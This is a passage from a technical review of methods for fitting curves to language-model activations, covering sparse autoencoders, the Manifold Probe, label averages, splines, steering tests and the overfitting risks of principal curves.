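They prove that a dictionary can capture a curve under fairly strict conditions. For a curve in a k-dimensional subspace, k of the dictionary's directions must span that subspace, and the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1). The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, like the one for character counts. The proof also assumes an idealized encoder. Ordinary sparse autoencoders usually allow only non-negative amounts of each direction, so two perpendicular directions can reach only a quarter of a circle centered on the origin.

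Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and analyzed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known curve, they added directions one at a time and measured how well the selected group reconstructed it. On average, the fit kept improving even when the number of directions was well above the dimension of the curve's subspace, which indicates dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where a direction labeled as cold weather is active at one end of the curve and another labeled as extreme heat is active at the other. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well overall without representing a whole curve in a few directions.

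If the group of directions is too small, the reconstructed points follow a chain of nearly straight pieces, and a principal curve fitted to them would have corners that the network's own curve does not have. It is better to use the directions only to define a subspace and then project the original activations onto it. Bhalla and colleagues compared the two methods on weekdays and colors and found that projection preserved the geometry better than partial reconstruction. But any other feature that overlaps with the subspace also affects the projection.

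The group still has to come from somewhere. Engels and colleagues had clustered directions by cosine similarity, but directions that span a circle can be nearly perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which directions are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ).

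The number hᵢ reflects how often direction i is active. After accounting for all other directions, Jᵢⱼ is positive if i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Directions that cover separate stretches of a curve exclude each other, so a strongly negative Jᵢⱼ is also a sign that i and j belong to the same curve.

In a small test on nine directions, three each for colors, weekdays and temperature, the Ising model separated the groups well but cosine similarity did not. Without labels, the method also found groups in a whole dictionary for temperature, colors and political bias, and a new one for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping unreliable, because directions with mixed roles blur the pattern.

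The strengths of the active directions can also form a curve by themselves. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows such curves for small sets of features, including color features. These curves come from which features occur together in the data, not from the angles between their directions. They might therefore give a useful order, but shape and length have to be measured in activation space.

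Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, train a dictionary of small blocks of directions, so they don't need to group directions afterwards. Only a few blocks are active for each input, but an active block can use all of its directions freely. In a test on sums of known curves and surfaces, the block that best matched each one recovered 93% to 97% of its variance on average, depending on the version of the method, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

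They also applied the method to InceptionV1, an image classifier in which earlier researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different orientations. A single block covered every orientation, and its activations formed a closed loop. A component that goes around once for each full turn of the curve in the image accounts for 59% of the block's variance. Components that go around twice and three times account for 18% and 12%.

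A principal curve fitted inside such a block would have a good chance of recovering the loop's order, but smoothing could make the loop much too short. Suppose each of the three components traces a circle at constant speed. Averaging over 30% of the loop then shrinks the first component to 86% of its original size, the second to 50% and the third to 11%. The smoothed loop would be about half as long as the original, even if every point were in the right order.

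### The Manifold Probe

When labels are available, Modell's Manifold Probe can find the subspace and the curve together. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict z itself. The first stage of the Manifold Probe instead learns which functions of z the activations predict best. It chooses a function f, weights w and a constant b to minimize

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and the third is a smoothness penalty, which is zero if f is a straight line and large if f bends sharply. We require f to have mean zero and mean square 1, since otherwise f = 0 would give a perfect score. The probe then finds further functions in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

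The second stage finds the direction that the network uses for each function. It regresses the activations on fₖ(z), which gives a direction uₖ equal to the average of fₖ(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄), where x̄ is the mean activation. The estimated curve is

φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where d is the number of functions. For fixed penalties, both stages have exact solutions, so the result does not depend on a starting line.

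The probe finds the invisible circle easily. With unlimited data and negligible penalties, the first two functions are √2 cos z and √2 sin z, or a rotation of them, because the first two coordinates predict them perfectly. The second stage gives u₁ = (1/√2, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1/√2, 0), so the estimated curve is (cos z, sin z, 0), which is correct however large the variance of ξ is. The probe also avoids model bias, as do spline fits through centroids, but the smoothness penalty can still flatten tight bends.

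The first stage can also handle some overlap between features. Suppose ξ affects two coordinates, so that x = (cos z + ξ, sin z, ξ). Projecting x onto the circle's plane leaves ξ in the first coordinate, but subtracting the third coordinate from the first gives cos z exactly. Training can find weights w that do this subtraction. They cannot cancel every overlapping feature if there are more features than dimensions.

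Modell trained the probe on Llama 2-7b's activations for half of the 29,503 dated songs, films and books, and tested it on the other half. At layer 16, Modell rotated the first five functions so that each was concentrated on a limited range of dates. Their R² values on the test half ranged from 0.34 to 0.44 and averaged 0.39. The rotation should leave this average almost unchanged, so the original five functions should also average about 0.39. The curve therefore describes the typical activation for a date, while individual titles scatter widely around it.

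This scatter causes a problem when fitting a principal curve to the probe's predictions. With unlimited data and negligible penalties, the average prediction of fₖ at a given z is fₖ(z) multiplied by that function's R². If R² is 0.4 for every function, the predictions center on a curve 40% as large as the true one. If R² is 0.6 for one function and 0.3 for another, the curve shrinks to 60% of its true size in one direction and 30% in the other. The order of points along the curve may survive, but its shape and length would be wrong. Projecting the activations onto the directions uₖ avoids the shrinkage but reintroduces interference from overlapping features.

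Modell also tested whether the curve affects the model's output. For 1,400 titles from the test half, Modell added 100 · φ̂(z) to the activation of the title's last token, using a three-dimensional curve fitted separately at each layer. Modell then measured the probability that the model completed a prompt about the release date with a year within two years of the target z. The effect varied considerably with the target year. It was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and disappeared by layer 20. Except for targets in the 1950s, the model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year.

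The experiment is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve, because multiplying by 100 moves the activation far from the curve. A comparison with steering along a straight line would help show whether the bends matter.

Modell says the probe needs many labeled examples relative to the number of dimensions, which could mean tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models. When fewer are available, Modell suggests first reducing the number of dimensions with principal components, although this could discard the feature.

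### When other features depend on the concept

The probe's derivation assumes that z and ξ are independent. If they are not, the average of fₖ(z)η(ξ) may be nonzero, and the second stage adds that average to uₖ.

Suppose that ξ in the circle example now depends on z, with mean a · cos z at each value of z. The estimated curve is then the ellipse (cos z, sin z, a cos z), which is 41% longer than it is wide when a = 1. The centroids move in the same way, so averaging by label does not remove the distortion. In Modell's data, the mix of songs, films and books might change with the release date. If so, the estimated curve for dates would include the average effect of that change.

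Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied how three language models represent quantities such as the digits, carries and partial products in two-digit addition and multiplication. These quantities are clearly not independent. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe for the last digit could therefore succeed by detecting the product.

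Kumar and colleagues used labels to find a subspace for each quantity and fitted several possible shapes within it. They then removed the subspaces of related quantities they had listed in advance and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as belonging to a quantity only if its advantage over a smooth baseline curve increased after the removal. This happened in 19% of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing. They classed the other 81% as inherited from related quantities.

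The proportion would probably be different for dates, since arithmetic links these quantities unusually closely. The test is also strict. For example, a shape counts as inherited even if the network represents the quantity by adding up its representations of related quantities. Even so, a subspace found using labels for one concept can clearly contain a shape that comes from another.

### Whether the method is still unsupervised

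If labels are used to choose the subspace, the whole procedure is supervised, even if the principal curve is fitted without them. Selecting prompts also uses prior knowledge, because the researcher decides which concept to vary. Choosing the subspace from blocks, or from groups of directions that are active together, is closer to unsupervised, because labels are needed only to interpret the result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction for dictionaries built from the average activations of labeled groups, which cover only the attributes supplied in advance.

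Finding the subspace without labels can make it less accurate. The same paper discusses a language task in GPT-2 small for which researchers already knew the relevant attributes. Some sparse autoencoders trained on data from the task came close to the labeled dictionary, but those trained on the model's general training data did worse on every test.

If researchers use labels to choose the subspace, a match between those labels and the order along the curve is weak evidence. With 4,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, linear readouts can generally place the points on a perfect circle in any order, even if the labels are random, and a principal curve would fit those readouts very well. The match is informative only for activations that were not used to choose the subspace.

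Coarse labels allow a more informative test. A researcher could choose the subspace using only the decade of each title, fit a principal curve to new titles, and check whether their order along the curve within each decade follows the exact year, since the decade labels contain no information about that order. If exact years are available for choosing the subspace, it is simpler to average the activations by year.

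## Curves fitted to models with known labels

No published study appears to have run the Hastie-Stuetzle algorithm on neural network activations. The closest work is *Probing the Geometry of Diffusion Models with the String Method* (2026), which computes approximate principal curves for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Those curves run through the space of the generated data, not through activations. The user also chooses their two endpoints, such as two shapes of the same protein, whereas Hastie-Stuetzle curves have no fixed endpoints.

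Researchers who fit curves to activations group the activations by the labeled value of a concept, average each group, and join the averages. An unsupervised fit would have to reproduce these curves, so we need to know how far to trust them.

### Counting characters in a line

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last newline. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped a collection of prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, averaged the activations after the second layer for each character count from 1 to 150, and applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages look like a helix in the first three components and twist in a more complicated way in the next three.

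Gurnee and colleagues found a similar curve using a dictionary of sparse features trained without character counts. Ten of its 10 million features respond to the count, each over a limited range. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count increases, and usually two features are active at once. When the activations were reconstructed from these ten features alone, their averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The researchers needed the counts to pick out the ten features but not to train them, so the curve is less likely to be just a product of averaging by label.

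They also ran two causal tests. In the first, they deleted the leading principal components of the averages from an early layer, and as a control they deleted a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the principal components made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. In the second, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. At the last two tokens, in three neighboring layers, they subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for a different count. Substituting only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

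The second test is good evidence that the model reads the count from this subspace, because it leaves everything else about the token unchanged. However, it only moves activations from one point on the curve to another, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a point off the curve.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that, after an activation is projected into the six dimensions, the nearest point on the curve summarizes the model's estimate of the count. In principal curve terms, that point's position along the curve is the activation's projection index. Their method uses labels to place the curve and projection to read positions from it, whereas principal curve methods use projection for both.

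### Averaging by label and by projection

In Modell's notation, with φ(z) for the point on the curve and η(ξ) for everything else, averaging by label gives

E[x | z] = φ(z) + E[η(ξ) | z].

If the rest of the activation is independent of z, the last term is the same vector for every value of z, so the averages trace the true curve apart from a constant shift. They have no model bias because they don't depend on where the points project onto the curve.

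A principal curve instead averages the points that project to the same position on it. Noise moves points along the curve, so each average includes activations from neighboring values of the concept. Averaging by label avoids this mixing, so it would give the noisy circle its true radius, whereas the principal curve lies outside the true circle.

Grouping activations by an estimated character count, rather than the true count, would mix activations with different true counts. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to classify activations by count, and the typical error was 5 characters. With an estimate that accurate, the group for 42 would contain many activations with true counts anywhere from 37 to 47.

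A curve fitted with labels will therefore usually fail the self-consistency test, even if it is exactly the generating curve, so failing the test is not evidence against it. Label averages also have a clearer target than Hastie-Stuetzle curves. According to *Principal Graphs and Manifolds* (2008), a Hastie-Stuetzle curve for a finite data set is defined only as whatever the algorithm returns. A label average estimates φ(z), and we can say how its error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

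Labels do not remove estimation bias, however. Grouping years into decades pulls each average inside any bend, just as a running average does. Smoothing the averages afterwards has a similar effect. For many evenly spaced averages, a smoothing spline, which penalizes the curve's second derivative, multiplies the height of a ripple by about

1/(1 + c/w⁴),

where w is the ripple's wavelength and c depends on the strength of the penalty. A spline that keeps 90% of the height of one ripple keeps only 36% of the height of a ripple half as long. A spline that passes exactly through every average avoids this shrinkage, but it also passes through all their random errors, which in many dimensions make the curve too long.

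The independence condition can fail too. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text with a hidden variable that switches among eight states. The model's average activations for these states formed a ring. But activations also carry traces of earlier text. If each state tends to follow its neighbors on the ring, traces of the previous state would pull neighboring averages together, and a ring could appear even if the model did not arrange the states that way. The study therefore recomputed the averages using only the text before each document's first switch.

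### Splines through centroids

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to Llama-3.1-8B's activations and to its outputs. They used simple questions, such as what day comes four days after Monday, whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. For each question, they took the last token's activation at layer 28 and reduced it to 64 principal components. This reduction discards nothing for weekdays, because the activations from 49 prompts can vary in at most 48 dimensions.

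They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a cubic spline, a chain of smoothly joined cubic polynomials, to the averages. The spline had no smoothing penalty, so it passed exactly through each average. For letters and ages, they ordered the averages by label. For weekdays and months, they ordered them by their angle in the plane of the first two components, without using the calendar.

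The second curve runs through the model's output probabilities. For two outputs p and q, the distance is

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖/√2,

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no possible answer. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the outputs for each answer and fitted a spline to these averages as well. They then asked whether points far apart along the activation curve are also far apart along the output curve. The table gives the correlations. The last column replaces distance along the activation curve with straight-line distance.

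| Task | Prompts | Values | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 84 | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 48 | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 909 | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The two correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look because they are partly built into the method. The labels force both curves to visit the ages in the same order, so the distance between two ages on either curve is a sum over the same steps. Even if the step lengths varied by half their average and were unrelated between the two curves, the correlation with 91 ages would still be about 0.98. This would hold for any order of the ages, as long as both curves used the same one. A correlation of 0.999 suggests that the steps are fairly even on both curves, which is a weaker result than a shared geometry.

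On a perfect circle, straight-line distance and distance along the circle have a correlation of about 0.98. The correlations for weekdays and months are 0.89 and 0.53, which suggests that the fitted loops are not flat circles. They may bend into other dimensions, as Modell and colleagues found for the same concepts. Errors in the averages could also contribute, since each weekday and month average comes from only seven prompts. The letter averages come from two prompts each, so the detailed shape of that curve is even less certain.

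Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small network trained to predict the next image in a driving game where a car must build up speed to get out of a valley. They divided the car's position into 100 bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and fitted a smoothing spline. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. This agreement is largely a result of the method, because they calculated the "output" from an activation's distances to points on the activation curve.

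The driving game shows how hard it is to tell open curves from loops. Positions in the valley form an interval, with a wall at one end and the goal near the other, but the fitted curve looks closed because the network's activations for the wall and the goal are close together.

### Calendar order as a test

The weekday loop allows a simple test. Seven days can go around a loop in

6!/2 = 360

different orders, if we ignore the starting point and the direction. If the arrangement of the averages had nothing to do with the calendar, the correct order would come up once in 360 times, or about 0.3% of the time. Wurgaft and colleagues found the correct order at the one layer they studied. The test is less convincing if a researcher searches for the best layer. With 32 independent attempts, one for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the chance of at least one correct order is about 8.5%.

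The test is valid only if the seven groups of prompts differ in nothing but their answers. The weekday prompts come close. The seven questions with a given answer, such as Friday, include each starting day once and each number from one to seven once. If the activation also contained a vector for the starting day and another for the number, each would add the same amount to every group's average, so neither could create a loop.

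The month prompts are not balanced in this way, because the numbers in these questions also run only from one to seven. Questions with the answer December have starting months from May to November, and questions with the answer January have starting months from June to December, so the two sets share six of their seven starting months. This overlap makes the correct order weaker evidence than it would seem from the roughly 20 million ways to order twelve months around a loop.

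This overlap could produce a loop by itself. Suppose the activation contained only a vector for the starting month, with no information about the answer, and the twelve vectors were perpendicular and equally long. The averages for neighboring answers would be close together because they share most of their starting months. In the first two principal components, the averages would form a perfect circle in calendar order, which would account for 80% of the variance among them. The ages have the same problem, since neighboring answers usually share nine of their ten starting ages. The overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing these activations changes the model's answers, but it makes the month loop weaker evidence than the weekday loop.

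The order test doesn't check the points between the weekdays. A spline gives a position for halfway between Monday and Tuesday, but no question has that answer. Seven evenly spaced points also don't determine the shape of the curve between them. For instance, a component that goes around four times per week has the same value at every weekday as one that goes around three times in the opposite direction. The spline is just one smooth curve through the points. The averages could have the right order even if the activations form seven separate clumps, as Gupta and colleagues conclude.

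Concepts with many values, such as age, allow a better test. A researcher could fit a spline through the average activations for the even ages and check whether the averages for the odd ages fall on it. If they do, the curve correctly predicts points it was not fitted to. The prompts for each answer would need a different design to rule out the effect of shared starting ages.

Averaging can also hide differences among prompts. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions by the size of the number to be added, up to 20. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles formed something like a curved cylinder. The model was less certain of its answers when the numbers were larger. A single average for each weekday would mix these circles, and no single φ(z) describes them all.

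### Steering along the curve

Steering experiments can test whether the shape of a curve affects the model's output. Wurgaft and colleagues chose pairs of answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, and moved the activation from one answer's average to the other's in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line. At each step they recorded the model's output, averaged over 16 prompts. Along the spline, the probability moved smoothly from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that are not neighbors, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

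The measure sums, over the path, the distance −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ) from each output p to the nearest point q on the output curve. A low total means the outputs resemble those the model normally gives.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line between the two averages. They used R² to measure how closely the resulting activation path followed the activation curve. The table gives both sets of results.

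| Task | Output deviation, spline | Output deviation, straight line | R², optimized path | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the deviation was 2.8 times as large for straight-line steering as for steering along the spline. Some of the extra deviation could come from losing other information about the prompt, because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while spline steering changed only the 64 components. A fairer comparison would move along a straight line within the same 64 components.

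Even then, the experiment would not isolate the effect of the smooth bends. The path from Tuesday to Friday along the spline passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, but so would a chain of three straight segments. If the chain worked just as well, it would be important to pass through the averages in order, but the shape of the path between them would hardly matter.

The reverse experiment is stronger evidence. The search began on the straight line and used no information about the activation curve beyond its two endpoints, yet the path bent towards the curve in all four tasks. The experiment's straight-line baseline also stays within the 64 components. However, the R² only counts directions in which the activation curve extends, so a path could deviate in other directions without lowering its score. For ages, the R² was only 0.47, so the optimized path was still far from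 the curve.

Together, the experiments show that activations near the curve produce more natural answers than activations inside it. They don't show that the model's activations pass through the points between weekdays when it answers ordinary questions.

### Comparing candidate shapes

A spline can take almost any shape, so a good fit doesn't distinguish a circle from a semicircle. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of possible shapes and measures how well each one fits. For example, if dates of the year lie on a circle, December 31 should be next to January 1, whereas on a line the two should be as far apart as possible.

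Each shape defines an ideal distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between any two labels. The method first finds points in three dimensions with those distances, then fits a linear map W from the activations to these points. It is therefore a linear probe whose targets lie on the proposed shape. The score comes from activations that the fit did not use:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²,

where the sums run over pairs of inputs and lower values are better. The held-out data is essential here, because each fit uses at most 500 activations, fewer than the number of dimensions.

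Tiblias and colleagues tested seven shapes on short stories about three people, each with a date, time or duration. Their three main models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with two to three billion parameters. In all three, a circle fitted dates of the year best, a semicircle fitted the years of historical events, and a line with logarithmic spacing fitted durations. The durations chosen for the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, which may explain the last result.

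The best-fitting shape also depended on the question. When the model had to say who did something first, activations at the end of the prompt fitted a circle of dates. When the question was about a season, activations for the same dates fitted separate clusters. Averaging activations by date across both kinds of question would mix the two shapes.

Often the scores were nearly tied, and Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the data 500 times to find a clear winner. They suggest that a model may have several valid representations of the same concept. A single curve could produce the same result, as a helix shows. Take

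φ(z) = (cos z, sin z, z), with z between 0 and 2π.

The linear map that keeps the first two coordinates gives a circle, and the one that keeps the third gives a line. Both shapes would get a perfect score, although the curve is neither. A low S therefore shows that a linear readout with the proposed shape exists, but not that the activations themselves have that shape, or even whether their curve is open or closed.

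The method can't distinguish shapes when there are only two categories, because two clusters have no order that could rule a shape out. When Tiblias and colleagues asked models which person did something in a warm or a cold month, the best-scoring shape varied from model to model.

A good fit doesn't guarantee that the model uses the shape well either. For dates, the circle fitted Qwen2.5-3B (−log S = 2.98) better than Llama-3.2-3B (−log S = 2.40). But Qwen answered only 36% of the questions correctly, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three names, while Llama answered 81% correctly.

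The study's causal test added noise to the activations of the date tokens in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in the subspace found by the method lowered accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had at least 100 dimensions. This shows that the model uses information in the subspace found by the method, but it is not evidence for a circle in particular, because noise would also disrupt a line or a set of clusters.

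### Averages and individual activations

All these methods fit curves to averages, and Bassi and Tomar warn that individual activations may lie far from such a curve. The warning also applies to their own study, which looked for curves in four kinds of ordered data: bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, table positions and number magnitude. They averaged the activations for each value in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component accounted for more than 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation needed two or three components, and table rows needed one to four.

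These percentages leave out the variation within each group. Suppose the averages lie on a line and have a variance of 1, while the activations around each average have a total variance of 9 perpendicular to it. The component along the line then explains 100% of the variance among the averages but only 10% of the variance among the activations.

The bracket results are better evidence that the models separate depth 0 from the other depths than that they represent depth along a curve. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activation for depth 0 points in a distinct direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One point far from a tight group always produces a dominant first principal component, whether or not the points in the group are in order. A probe for depth was right on at least 99% of its training examples but on only 53% to 57% of new ones.

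Bassi and Tomar tested whether the subspace matters by replacing an activation's top three components with those of a token that had a different label. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, the probe's accuracy fell from 93% to 43%, while replacing three random directions changed it by about 0.1 percentage points. But the test had a large effect for the magnitude of numbers too, where they had found no orderly curve, so it shows where the label information is but not how the model arranges it. It is also weaker causal evidence than steering or the substitution of character counts, because it measures a probe's accuracy instead of the model's answers.

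### The missing unsupervised fit

Wurgaft and colleagues write that an unsupervised way to fit these curves would make their approach much more widely applicable. They needed to know the possible answers in advance and, for letters and ages, the order of those answers. Their fit for weekdays was partly unsupervised, since they took the order from the activations, but they still used labels to choose which activations to average.

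They also say that steering requires a way to move along the curve, not just a fit. A principal curve would provide this, since it gives each activation a position, and each position corresponds to a point in activation space. The method from Bhalla and colleagues groups directions, but a researcher would still have to order the activations within each group.

The weekday data would be poorly suited to the Hastie-Stuetzle algorithm, because 49 activations in seven groups leave too few points to average at each position. The character counts are more promising, because they have 150 closely spaced values and more text can always be processed. A researcher could fit a principal curve inside the six-dimensional subspace without using the counts, then compare it with the curve through the average activation for each count. The subspace would still depend on the counts, but the comparison would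 show how much of the known curve the algorithm recovers by itself.

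## How a fit can report a curve that is not there

The Hastie-Stuetzle algorithm returns a curve whatever the data look like. The curve may follow noise, or it may follow a real pattern in the data that reveals little about how the network represents a concept. For character counts, a researcher can compare the fitted curve with the average activations for known counts, but this check isn't possible in a search without labels.

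### Why distance is a poor guide to the span

In regression, people usually choose the amount of smoothing by cross-validation. They leave out each data point in turn, fit the rest, and measure the error in predicting the missing point. The average of these errors estimates the error on new data. If no points were left out, a span of zero would give zero error, because each point would predict itself.

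Hastie considered choosing the span by cross-validation, using the distance from each left-out point to the curve, but concluded that this would still favor a span of zero. In regression, a left-out point has a fixed value of the explanatory variable, and the error is measured at that value. With a principal curve, the error is measured from the closest position on the curve, so a curve that winds through the whole cloud has a small error for almost every point.

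Suppose 100 points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. The average squared distance from the data to the horizontal midline is 1/12, or about 0.083. If a winding curve passes through all 100 points, a new point's average squared distance to the nearest of them is 1/(100π), or about 0.003, ignoring edge effects. Cross-validation would therefore select the winding curve, with an error about 26 times smaller, although the square has no curve in it.

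The problem is less severe in many dimensions. In the earlier example of a circle in 4,096 dimensions, with noise of 0.05 in every coordinate, a new point lies at a squared distance of about 10.2 from the true circle. A curve through every training point also includes the noise of those points. It comes closest to a new point about halfway between two training points, where the squared distance is about 15.4. For a curve through averages of 50 points, the squared distance is about 10.4. Held-out distance would reject the winding curve here, but only because the noise is independent and fills thousands of dimensions. Reducing the data to a few dimensions makes most fits practical, but it also brings the problem back.

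Hastie instead cross-validates each coordinate with the positions held fixed. The algorithm first converges with a fairly large span, which gives every point a position λᵢ, so each coordinate becomes an ordinary regression on λ. Cross-validation then leaves out each point i in turn, smooths the others, predicts the missing coordinate at λᵢ, and sums the squared errors over all points and coordinates. For a running average of k points, this needs no refitting, because leaving a point out of its own average multiplies its residual by k/(k − 1).

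The positions still come from a curve fitted to all the data, including the held-out point. If that curve were the winding one in the square, neighbors along it would also be neighbors in the square, so they would predict each other's coordinates well and the method would again select the winding curve. The method therefore needs a smooth curve to start from. In the thesis, the algorithm takes only one more step after choosing the span, so the curve has little chance to start winding.

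### Overfitting on a helix

Hastie fitted a principal curve to 150 points from a helix in three dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each coordinate. The average squared distance from the points was 1.11 for the principal component line and fell to 0.217 as the span shrank from 40% to 20%. Cross-validation then gave a span of 10%, which suited the two coordinates that go around the helix but made the third, which rises steadily, too wiggly. Choosing a separate span for each coordinate gave 7%, 9% and 35% and removed the wiggles.

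Using a separate smoothing span for each coordinate could also help with activations, but probably only after rotating them to principal components. A raw coordinate is likely to mix the gentle and wavy parts of a curve, so no single span would suit it.

The average squared distance from the data to the final curve was 0.162, which is less than the expected value of about 0.18. The noise variance is 0.09 per coordinate, and only the two directions perpendicular to the curve contribute to the distance. As in Hastie's circle example, the gap comes from overfitting.

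The correction again depends on the number of parameters, which for a running average of k out of n points is about n/k per coordinate. Hastie's smoother used 9.7 on average, or 29.1 in total. With two perpendicular directions for each of 150 points, the correction factor is

300 / (300 − 29.1) = 1.11,

which brings the distance back up to 0.179.

In high dimensions, the distance can look almost exactly right when the shape is badly wrong. In the 4,096-dimensional circle example, the distance needs a correction of only 2% when each average uses 50 points. But the random error in each average has a length of about 0.45, which is more than the 0.31 that should separate neighboring averages.

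### Minimizing something other than distance

Principal curves are saddle points of the average squared distance, so a method that minimizes this distance must restrict the curve in some way, even with unlimited data. Gerber and Whitaker (2013), in *Regularization-Free Principal Curve Estimation*, contrast this with regression, where the need for smoothing disappears as the sample grows. They instead use the objective mentioned earlier, whose minima are principal curves.

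Their method reverses the usual calculation. Instead of choosing a curve and projecting the data onto it, they choose a function λ that assigns a position to every point in space. The curve is then the average of the data at each position:

g(s) = E[X | λ(X) = s].

This makes the curve self-consistent whatever λ is, but the line from a data point to its assigned position may not be perpendicular to the curve. The objective penalizes that:

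q² = E[((g(λ(X)) − X) · g′(λ(X)))²].

The inner product is zero when the line is perpendicular. Gerber and Whitaker prove that q is zero at every critical point. Since q² cannot be negative, every critical point is a minimum. These minima are principal curves in the same weaker sense as in Gerber's autoencoder result.

This objective does not reward a curve for getting closer to the data, so winding through the data brings no benefit. But it may not be penalized either, because the minima include single points and space-filling curves. Gerber and Whitaker acknowledge that choosing among these minima requires another criterion.

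With finite data, a curve through every data point also has q = 0, because every difference g(λ(x)) − x is zero. The objective therefore doesn't rule out overfitting. The program still smooths the data by calculating λ as a weighted average of parameters attached to the data points, and g from local straight-line fits. Gradient descent adjusts the widths of both, starting from the distances between neighboring points. The user doesn't have to set a smoothness penalty, but the result depends on where the search starts.

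Gerber and Whitaker showed this dependence using 150 noisy points from a half circle. When they started from the true positions, minimizing q moved the curve towards the half circle, while minimizing distance made it bend more and more, even when they used held-out data to decide when to stop. When they started from positions along the half circle's axis of symmetry, minimizing q returned approximately the straight axis. As with the tall parabola earlier, the axis is self-consistent but puts opposite halves of the arc at the same positions. We therefore can't tell from a value of q near zero which of the two curves we have found.

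The experiment closest to activations used noisy 560-pixel images of a face. The two objectives reached similar distances, but minimizing q gave much better-looking reconstructions. But the fit was a three-dimensional surface, so the experiment didn't test recovery of a curve. Gerber and Whitaker leave convergence rates and error bounds open and give no guarantee about how close the starting positions must be.

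Computation could also be a problem. In the simplest version of the method, one gradient step takes on the order of n³D operations for n points in D dimensions, or about 10¹⁵ for Modell's 29,503 titles reduced to 50 dimensions. Ignoring distant points makes the method much faster, but this helps less when all the points are about equally far apart, as they tend to be in high dimensions.

### Horseshoes

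More data reduces overfitting, but it does not remove arches and loops that come from gradual similarity between neighboring values. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) took the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 questions in 2005 and measured how often each pair disagreed. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into points in a few dimensions. The resulting points formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

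A simple model explains the shape. The members of one party are spaced evenly along a straight line from 0 to 1, ordered from left to right, and position on this line is the model's only variable. Each bill splits the line at a random point, and members on one side vote yes while those on the other vote no. Two members disagree when the split falls between them, so they disagree with probability equal to the distance d between them.

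Diaconis and colleagues replaced d with 1 − e^(−d), which compresses large distances, because they trusted small distances more. If u is a member's position minus 1/2, the first two coordinates from the scaling are then approximately proportional to

sin(3.67u) and cos(6.39u).

The first coordinate rises over most of the range, while the second rises to a peak in the middle and falls again. Plotted together, they form an arch. The second coordinate separates moderates from both extremes, so a reader could easily mistake it for a second political variable.

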